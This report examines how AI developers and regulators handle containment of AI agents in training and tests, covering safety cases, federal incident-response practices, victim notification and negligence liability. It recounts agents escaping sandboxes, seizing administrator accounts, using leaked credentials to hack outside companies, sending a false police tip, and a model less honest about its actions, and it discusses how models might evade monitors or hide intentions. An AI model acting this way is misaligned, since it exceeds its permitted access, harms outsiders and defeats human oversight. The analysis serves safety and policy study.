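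OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't said what improvement would be enough, so outsiders can't check whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about the model more than its sandbox. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about what it had done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. Good results for one model are evidently weak evidence about its successor, so developers need to repeat the tests for each new model.

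Anthropic also stopped work after its own incidents, halting outside hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. The rules for evaluators that it published at the end of that month are in effect conditions for resuming such tests. Anthropic later decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but it said this decision was independent of any security incident, according to TechCrunch.

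### A safety case before a run begins

A safety case is meant to make the developer justify a run beforehand, whereas a pause usually begins after something has gone wrong. Anthropic, following the UK AI Safety Institute, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, where, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the argument is about whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about whether to develop a system at all.

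OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines call for evidence on three claims and cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

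**The training doesn't teach bad behaviour.** The developer should use agents and people to find faulty tasks, including those that let a model score well by cheating, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test. It should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run can't go ahead. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automatic graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that earns higher scores, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

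To test whether the model can get out, the developer should use checkpoints from the frontier run itself to attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model might touch. It should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards.

**Someone will notice and stop it.** The monitors should have high recall, catching nearly all cases of the known kinds of misbehaviour, and priority alerts should have deadlines.

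The guidelines are also meant to stop a team from approving its own work. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not help write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. The executives who lead the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The developer should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a flaw in the sandbox, might invalidate the case. OpenAI said in September that it was still putting these practices in place.

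### A small safety case, and where it breaks

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 20,000 attempts at the package-fixing task. The developer's main claim is that the training won't seriously harm anyone outside the company. The figures below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward looking for a way out | Reviewers checked that every task has a solution inside the sandbox | An impossible task slips through, or the model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
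| A model that tries to get out will fail | An earlier checkpoint made 1,000 escape attempts, and none worked | The model becomes a better hacker, or an engineer changes a network setting |
| Responders will stop an escape in time | The monitor caught 95% of staged escapes | The model escapes in a way nobody staged, or does harm within minutes |

1,000 failed escape attempts don't prove that escape is impossible. If the true success rate were 0.3%, a tester would still see no successes in 1,000 independent attempts about 5% of the time. At a 0.3% success rate, 20,000 determined attempts would produce about 60 escapes, and a monitor that misses 5% of them would miss about three.

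Most models in training won't be trying to escape, so the real number should be far lower, but this argument depends on the first claim. The evidence for the first and third claims can also fail together, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions would look well behaved to the reviewers and be more likely to evade the monitor. Whoever writes the dissent report should look for this kind of shared weakness. To strengthen the third claim, the developer could add a monitor that reads only actions and network traffic, so that it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being honest.

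The case would also have to be tied to a particular configuration. OpenAI's September incident began with a wrong setting, which earlier tests on the correct setting would not have revealed. Since the model changes throughout the run, the developer would also have to repeat the escape tests on newer checkpoints, with enough supervision to keep the tests from causing an incident.

Anthropic says a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can yet calculate such a bound convincingly for a frontier model. A more modest case would still be useful if it named in advance the findings that must stop the run, because a team under pressure to continue would then find it harder to explain away a warning.

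### Who checks the developer's judgement

The main criticism of all these rules is that the developer writes them, decides whether it has met them and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, since the old one took too little account of danger during development. But if a company can revise a limit when it reaches it, the limit constrains the company less than outsiders might assume.

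OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI or its parent organisation, and OpenAI doesn't say that either will examine every case.

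OpenAI did stop, even though this put it at some disadvantage, and it voluntarily published flaws in its own defences, which suggests its rules had some force. Its decisions to restart are harder to defend, because it based them on evidence that outsiders hadn't verified, and one of those decisions soon looked wrong.

Laboratories have responded by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI grants the access each assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

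Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models do this in tests or have tried to in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions concern the weakest parts of a safety case. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

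An earlier pilot suggests that this kind of access is worth having. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

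The November agreements came too late to affect any of that year's restarts, and under OpenAI's guidelines its own executives hold the vetoes. An evaluator can therefore expose a bad decision but probably can't prevent one unless the developer chooses to wait for the findings.

Shared capability limits would make it harder for one company to change its own. In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on such limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before exceeding them. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't reproduce them because they come from its internal code. An embedded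 evaluator with access to that code could check the scores, but not whether the limit is low enough.

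## What do governments ask of containment?

The US federal government has so far preferred to give advice on containment, although a government could set a limit that no laboratory can revise for itself. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

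The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this wording to an executive order on official vocabulary, so the term doesn't limit the practices to machines smarter than people.

### Control incidents and near misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

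Under this definition, the models in the Irregular incidents broke an implicit rule, even though none of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope. Nobody who sets a hacking exercise against a fictional company means to authorise attacks on real ones.

A near miss, according to National Law Review, is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's first warning, on 8 May, probably qualifies, since an agent tried to reach the internet through the company's package server and failed. A connection that somebody left open but no model used would probably qualify too, and such cases are likely to be much more common than actual attacks.

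The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both. But a control incident needn't involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and use of physical machinery.

### Why an attacker's text counts as an instruction

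The agencies count an action as instructed even if an "adversarial source" directed it, so they don't classify a leak caused by a planted command as a control incident. They also exclude harm done by a model in which someone has planted a backdoor.

This is a sensible way to divide incident response. After an attack, responders look for the attacker and fix the vulnerability. If there was no attacker, they need to learn why the model acted as it did and whether other copies will do the same. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its general incident guidance, with one part for cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

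As a test of containment, though, the definition leaves out a lot. A developer who gives an agent an open network and an unprotected password has confined it badly, whether or not an attacker exploits them. Counting only control incidents would exclude the failures that attackers cause.

The distinction is also hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article by a specialist at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, who points out that investigators often don't know an agent's intent yet. They do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. It seems safest to treat every unexplained action as a control incident until someone finds a planted instruction.

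The definition is harder to apply when agents direct one another. In July one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO". If a fellow agent could count as an "adversarial source", part of that attack would fall outside the definition. The agencies can hardly have intended this, since they wrote the definition to cover groups of agents. But in a worm like the one Green describes, an attacker writes the original instruction and agents then spread it, so it isn't obvious which of their actions would count as instructed.

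### The five stages

| Stage | Practices | Some of what the agencies ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | Assess the risk before a run, hold drills, bring in outside auditors |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, harness, host and network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Save model weights and refused actions; stop the affected agents automatically |
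| Recover | Checking containment before a restart | Rebuild from verified copies; confirm that every layer works |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders |

Most of the containment measures come under the first practice. Developers should follow least privilege, use single-use infrastructure where possible, restrict network access to a strict allowlist, and route all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. The package-fixing agent would get a fresh machine for each attempt, a credential that can only download, and one recorded route to the package index.

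OpenAI's package server was similar to a gateway, and it became the way out. The agencies guard against this by assuming that agents will often find misconfigurations and flaws. A developer who followed their advice but didn't apply that assumption to the gateway itself could end up with much the same design as OpenAI's.

Developers should also identify and restrict the ways an agent could persist after someone stops it, such as code that relaunches itself. The agencies single out two of these ways, copying the model's weights and running the model unmonitored. Either would make shutdown much less useful, because the model could keep running somewhere else.

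The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as bad behaviour. This rule is useful because an agent that disables its monitor also triggers its own shutdown. When a run goes wrong, the agencies want the affected agents to stop automatically and similar agents to pause. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff instead advised that the hacking test could continue.

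Monitoring should include canaries, which are planted items that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. One example is a fake password stored on the host, which an agent that stayed in its sandbox could never use. The agencies also tell developers to assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. During an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and any model that helps should come from a different family than the model being investigated. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation.

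Before agents restart, the developer should show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI might have passed a narrow version of this test on 7 July, because it had blocked the route its agents had used to become administrators of the package server. The agents found other routes within about a day. A replay shows only that one route is closed, so the developer also needs to make a fresh attempt to break out. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, but using AI systems only where stray actions couldn't harm critical systems.

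They also ask for "training-safe recovery", which means that if an incident happens during training, the repair shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it could make the behaviour harder to detect, because the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

The agencies let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A run should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and one assessment can cover several runs. This is less demanding than it sounds, because leaders can be satisfied without knowing about a problem. OpenAI's leaders may well have been satisfied on 7 July, since they didn't know about the message board. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, who can help fill such gaps, but an auditor who finds the risk too high can't stop the run.

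### What the law requires

A June 2026 executive order created another voluntary arrangement. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), developers would give the government access to leading models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation, so that agencies can assess the models' hacking abilities. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The order bars agencies from using the arrangement to require government approval of models before release. Government access also comes late in a model's development, whereas the breaches of 2026 happened during training and internal tests.

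State law goes further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company uses outside parties to assess these risks, which is weaker than requiring an independent audit. But SB 53 sets no level of containment, so a company that promised only ordinary containers would keep that promise by using them.

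A clause in SB 53 could give the federal practices some legal force. It requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. A company that wrote the October practices into its framework would then have to follow them in California.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts separately if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception, and lawyers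 could dispute whether it does. It was clearly a control incident under the federal definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on a published framework but has a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large Pentagon AI suppliers the same 72 hours to report security incidents.

The European Union comes closest to asking for containment explicitly. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, though "adequately" is open to interpretation. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its security measures treat a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage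 as a kind of insider threat, and they include sandboxing models, for instance in virtual machines. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

Even the Code doesn't specify how hard a sandbox must be to escape. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objective, and the kind of virtual machine that failed against GPT 5.6-Cyber would still count as a virtual machine under the Code. Regulators have reason to avoid a fixed technical standard, because a better model could make it obsolete within months. They could still require a result, such as a sandbox withstanding a supervised escape attempt by the model it will hold, but none of these texts includes such a requirement.

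### How long victims waited

The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that weren't its final target. Notification was slow in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made about 30 disclosures of agents acting without authority between July and October, according to the Mitiga executive's TechRadar opinion piece on the practices. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

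One of those parties was Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, which Australians use for public health insurance. OpenAI took 84 days to report that breach. The false tip to the Philadelphia police dates from 18 July and went undetected for 72 days. The Gemini breach hit three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it.

Evidence is often lost during delays of this length because companies typically keep their logs for only 90 days. A victim told on day 84 has six days to save its earliest records, and one told after four months has probably lost them. The developer's transcripts show what the agent tried to do and the responses it received, but the victim's logs may be the only record of what happened inside the victim's systems.

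A legal deadline would fix only part of this problem. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and those 15 days would have started only after the 72-day delay in Philadelphia. Only better monitoring can shorten the time to discovery. SB 53 also requires developers to report to the state but not to tell the victim.

The Philadelphia tip shows another gap, this time in the duty to notify. The tip was an unauthorised message to an outsider, one of the agencies' examples of a control incident, but the agent didn't need to compromise a police computer to send it. According to National Law Review's summary, the duty covers parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and it's unclear whether that includes someone who merely received a false message. The police had as much need to know as any hacked company, since officers can act on a tip the day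 it arrives.

### The identities agents use

The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the agencies wrote for laboratories, although none of the outside victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit. He also says the layers the agencies want monitored leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The system that receives an agent's request writes its own log, and he considers that log better evidence than the agent's account of itself because the agent normally can't edit it.

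BeyondTrust's specialist thought the same document's strongest parts were about identity, even though the agencies rarely use the word. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in the subject. The disagreement is partly about emphasis. The agencies ask developers to limit an agent's access and revoke credentials it has obtained, and they cite a federal report on protecting identity tokens.

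Governments ask a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls, which limits containment. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and OpenAI could not cancel them. The BeyondTrust article gives a commercial example from October, when a service called OpenCode told some users that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak. Containment therefore includes notifying victims quickly, because they may be the only ones able to cut off the agent's access.

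Governments have given some advice to organisations that use agents, so the charge that they have ignored them is too strong. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes guidance that five countries issued for these organisations in May 2026. The countries list privilege and accountability among the main risks, and advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing the threats. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May also raised the complaint about identity, calling for better control of agents' accounts and credentials. They asked for stronger contract terms on telling customers about incidents, and warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services.

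All of this does little for a victim that has no contract with the laboratory. Hugging Face could have negotiated notice terms with OpenAI as a customer, but the Philadelphia police had no reason to expect a message from an AI model that was being tested.

### Proving that agents can stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill that a buyer could require. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then confirms that it is doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The agent gets no access until it passes. The proposal is mainly for national security and critical infrastructure. It includes drills for teams of agents, because OpenAI's agents acted together in ways that tests of single agents could have missed.

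The federal practices already call for drills and for working shutdown mechanisms before a restart. A stand-down drill adds a clear result that an outsider can check. For the package-fixing agent, the tester would order it to stand down partway through a task, then look for programs still running, try the agent's credentials to confirm they no longer work, and check whether any helper agents had continued.

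A drill is more useful for testing whether the organisation can cut the agent off than for testing whether the agent obeys. An agent that suspects a drill may obey more readily than it would in a real incident, but its cooperation matters much less if the harness stops passing on its commands and its credentials expire. The tester also has to look for access that the organisation never granted. When OpenAI shut down its test on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, which an order to stop would have left in place.

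### Official inquiries

Voluntary reports let a company choose much of what outsiders learn. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to a designated authority from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. In both, the developer gives the first account, but officials conducting an inquiry can ask for what it left out.

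The US Federal Trade Commission and the Australian parliament have both taken up the matter. The Commission can demand documents and enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could therefore compare a laboratory's public statements about containment with its internal records, even though no federal law specifies how strong a sandbox must be. An Australian parliamentary committee can question witnesses and recommend new laws, but it can't find a company liable. In the Medicare case, either body would help most by establishing how many of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew and how many passed after, because better monitoring would shorten the first period and only a duty to notify would shorten the second.

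## How would a court judge whether containment was reasonable?

An official inquiry can establish what happened, but a company that wants compensation for a break-in usually has to sue, most likely for negligence. For *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*, a WIRED report, Newman (2026) asked researchers and lawyers who is responsible when an agent goes rogue. They said American courts hadn't decided enough relevant cases to give a clear answer. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a laboratory confined an agent with reasonable care, so any argument about how negligence rules apply to an escaped agent is untested.

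*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives a detailed forecast of how English courts would apply existing law to AI harms that nobody intended. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel chaired by a leading judge. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier statements from the same panel.

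In both countries, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage that the law compensates. Suppose an AI agent in a hacking test escapes containment and breaks into the servers of a small software company that has never dealt with the laboratory running the test.

### Duty to a stranger

American courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including harm to property, to take reasonable care. The software company would argue that the laboratory created such a risk by removing a model's safeguards and telling it to hack. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers could be liable in England if they have created a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

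The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts in both countries are reluctant to let strangers recover purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't follow from an injury or damage to property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak near Los Angeles. The software company has a better case than they did, because the agent interfered with the company's own servers. But if the agent only copied files, the laboratory would argue that the cost of investigating is purely financial too.

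### Breach and the cost of a precaution

A developer breaches its duty by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known precise version of that standard comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

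Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a $200,000 check of a test network cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. The check prevents an expected loss of $400,000 (4% of $10 million), twice its cost, so the developer should carry it out.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the answer depends heavily on them. In the following examples, the check always removes four-fifths of the risk.

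| Chance of loss without the check | Chance with it | Expected loss prevented | Does the formula require the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | $80,000 | No |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | $200,000 | Break-even |
| 5% | 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 2% | $800,000 | Yes |

A developer who is unsure which row applies should average the risks, weighted by their probabilities, rather than use the most likely row. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the average risk is 2.9%. The check then prevents about $232,000 of expected loss and is just worth its cost, though it wouldn't be if the risk were known to be 1%.

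New evidence can also move a developer from one row to another. OpenAI might have defended a low estimate in April, but it could hardly have done so on 7 July, after agents had taken over its package server.

Whether a cheap precaution is worth taking depends much less on the estimate of the risk. If trying to reach an outside address from each practice machine costs $500 of an engineer's time, it is worth doing even if it lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by only slightly more than one in 20,000. That makes the open connections in the Irregular tests hard to excuse. Physically separating a whole training cluster, however, costs so much that the estimate of the risk determines whether it is worth doing.

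Judges normally ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done and seldom ask them to do this arithmetic, but the formula helps explain which evidence matters. The burden includes the delay to the test, and the loss includes harm to outsiders as well as to the developer.

### After the first public incident

A developer is normally liable only for harm of a kind it could have foreseen, but it doesn't have to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Each side will therefore describe the harm at the level of detail that suits it. OpenAI would describe hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack, which few people would have predicted, while a victim would describe an agent that was told to hack, got out and hacked somebody else, which was much easier to predict.

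California takes the broader view in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented. Both can be right, since people can have good reason to expect something that has never happened before.

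An English commentary on the legal website Mondaq notes that OpenAI also said it expected such incidents to become more common. It raises the possibility that the first escape was unforeseeable but the next one won't be. By 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was telling clients that an agent would go rogue sooner or later. A developer whose agent escaped after that would find it very hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the escape.

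The date the risk became public matters less if a developer already had private warnings. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, so a court could find that the company had notice then. The attacks during Anthropic's tests happened before OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic could argue more plausibly that nobody expected a model to mistake real companies for practice targets. Anthropic would have more difficulty arguing that nobody could foresee a wrongly configured network.

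According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The UKJT is more protective of companies whose general-purpose models cause harm when other people use them in unforeseeable ways, but that protection wouldn't help a laboratory that chose the task and ran the test itself.

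### Custom, guidance and a company's own rules

OpenAI has publicly replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, that would come close to a defence of custom, the claim that a company took the same care as everyone else in its trade.

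Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

Following industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Custom should probably count for less among a few laboratories racing one another than in an old trade with a long safety record. A claimant could also cite a stricter practice elsewhere, such as METR's refusal to start a test when a control is unavailable, to show that the precaution was practical.

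Published guidance is similar evidence. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence or create a presumption of it, but the federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary. They also came too late to show what a prudent developer would have done in July. They will be more useful to someone harmed in 2027, particularly if most laboratories have adopted them by then.

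A developer's own policy can show that it knew about a risk and thought a precaution was workable. Courts don't usually treat such a policy as the legal standard, partly because companies would then have a reason to promise as little as possible. California alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. A broken promise matters more directly in that suit because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. That accusation could succeed even if the containment was reasonable.

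In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies to record every decision to reduce a guardrail before they make it. The record should include the risk assessment, the containment relied on and who gave approval. They say this can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But the record could also hurt a developer sued for negligence if it shows that someone considered and rejected a cheap precaution.

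### Repairs as evidence

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't prove negligence by pointing to a later measure that would have made the harm less likely. This limits how a claimant could use the restrictions OpenAI introduced after the breach, even though they look like an admission that the earlier ones were inadequate. California has a similar rule, and both are meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

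If Hugging Face sued, it therefore couldn't prove negligence by showing that OpenAI cut off the package server on 20 July. It could use the change for another purpose, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied this. The rule wouldn't cover the repairs of 5 to 7 July, because OpenAI made them before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Those repairs are strong evidence of what the company knew.

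Many American courts apply the rule only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it. OpenAI's published statement that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response might therefore be admissible, though its lawyers would surely object. A victim of a later escape could also use the July changes as evidence, because the developer would already have known about those precautions by then.

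### Causation and damage

The claimant must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. A laboratory that kept no record of its agents' commands may have been careless, but a record alone wouldn't have stopped a break-in. OpenAI could argue that agents skilled enough to find several unknown flaws would have got out even without the package server's connection. Freshfields says the UKJT expects this to be hard to prove where a system is too opaque for anyone to tell what would otherwise have happened.

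Developers can rerun their models with a precaution added, which gives a court better evidence than it usually has about what might have happened otherwise. But in Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5, a scope reminder usually worked when it came just before the next action and failed more often than not when it came three turns earlier. A civil court asks whether a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so moving the reminder three turns earlier could reverse its answer. The developer also holds the model and the transcripts, so the claimant would need access to them to check the results.

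A laboratory might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The UKJT accepts a version of this argument for misuse by people. For example, a knife manufacturer isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal made an independent choice. The UKJT treats an AI system's autonomous acts differently, partly because there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

The victim's conduct can also reduce the award. Irregular says the company attacked in its tests had poor security, and OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Either fact might lower the damages, but it would not excuse a laboratory for letting its agents attack strangers.

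Finally, the company must prove a real loss, such as repairs, lost business or the cost of an investigation. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything, so they might have little to claim even if the containment was plainly careless. Negligence law can therefore leave some of the worst near misses unexamined.

### When a contractor built the test

In American law, a company that hires an independent contractor isn't usually liable for the contractor's negligence. It is still liable for its own negligence, for example if it chooses an unsuitable contractor, gives bad instructions or keeps control of the dangerous part of the work. The company can also be liable for the contractor's negligence when the work is unusually dangerous, and a victim might try to extend these exceptions to hacking tests.

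Under these rules, a victim of the Irregular tests could sue both Irregular, which built the network, and Anthropic, which supplied the model and the mistaken prompt. Anthropic could argue it relied on a specialist. The victim would answer that the check was easy and that Anthropic had more reason than anyone to know what its model could do.

English law also has non-delegable duties, which an organisation can't pass to a contractor. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty to road users endangered by work on a highway. In the UKJT's example, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the trust may then seek a contribution from the party at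 fault.

None of these duties clearly protects a stranger from an AI agent that is being tested. The closest is the duty covering highway work, which also exposes passers-by to a danger they didn't choose, but a court would have to extend it to AI testing. A contract between the laboratory and the tester can determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't remove the victim's claim.

### The case for strict liability

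Some lawyers think negligence is the wrong test. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. If so, a careful developer would owe nothing under negligence for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives.

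Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for identifying abnormally dangerous activities. An article on Mondaq applies them to the 2026 incidents and concludes that "it isn't a close call". No court has adopted this argument, and there are objections on every factor.

| Factor | The article's argument | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents stole real credentials | Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006 |
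| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Agents broke into real infrastructure | The known intrusions caused no reported physical injuries |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Two well-resourced laboratories failed under different conditions | Both had left out practical precautions |
| Not a matter of common usage | Agents attacking networks on their own initiative are unlike ordinary software | Many companies use agents daily, though few test them with safeguards removed |
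| Inappropriate to the place | Models built for business use became tools of intrusion | This says nothing about where the tests took place |
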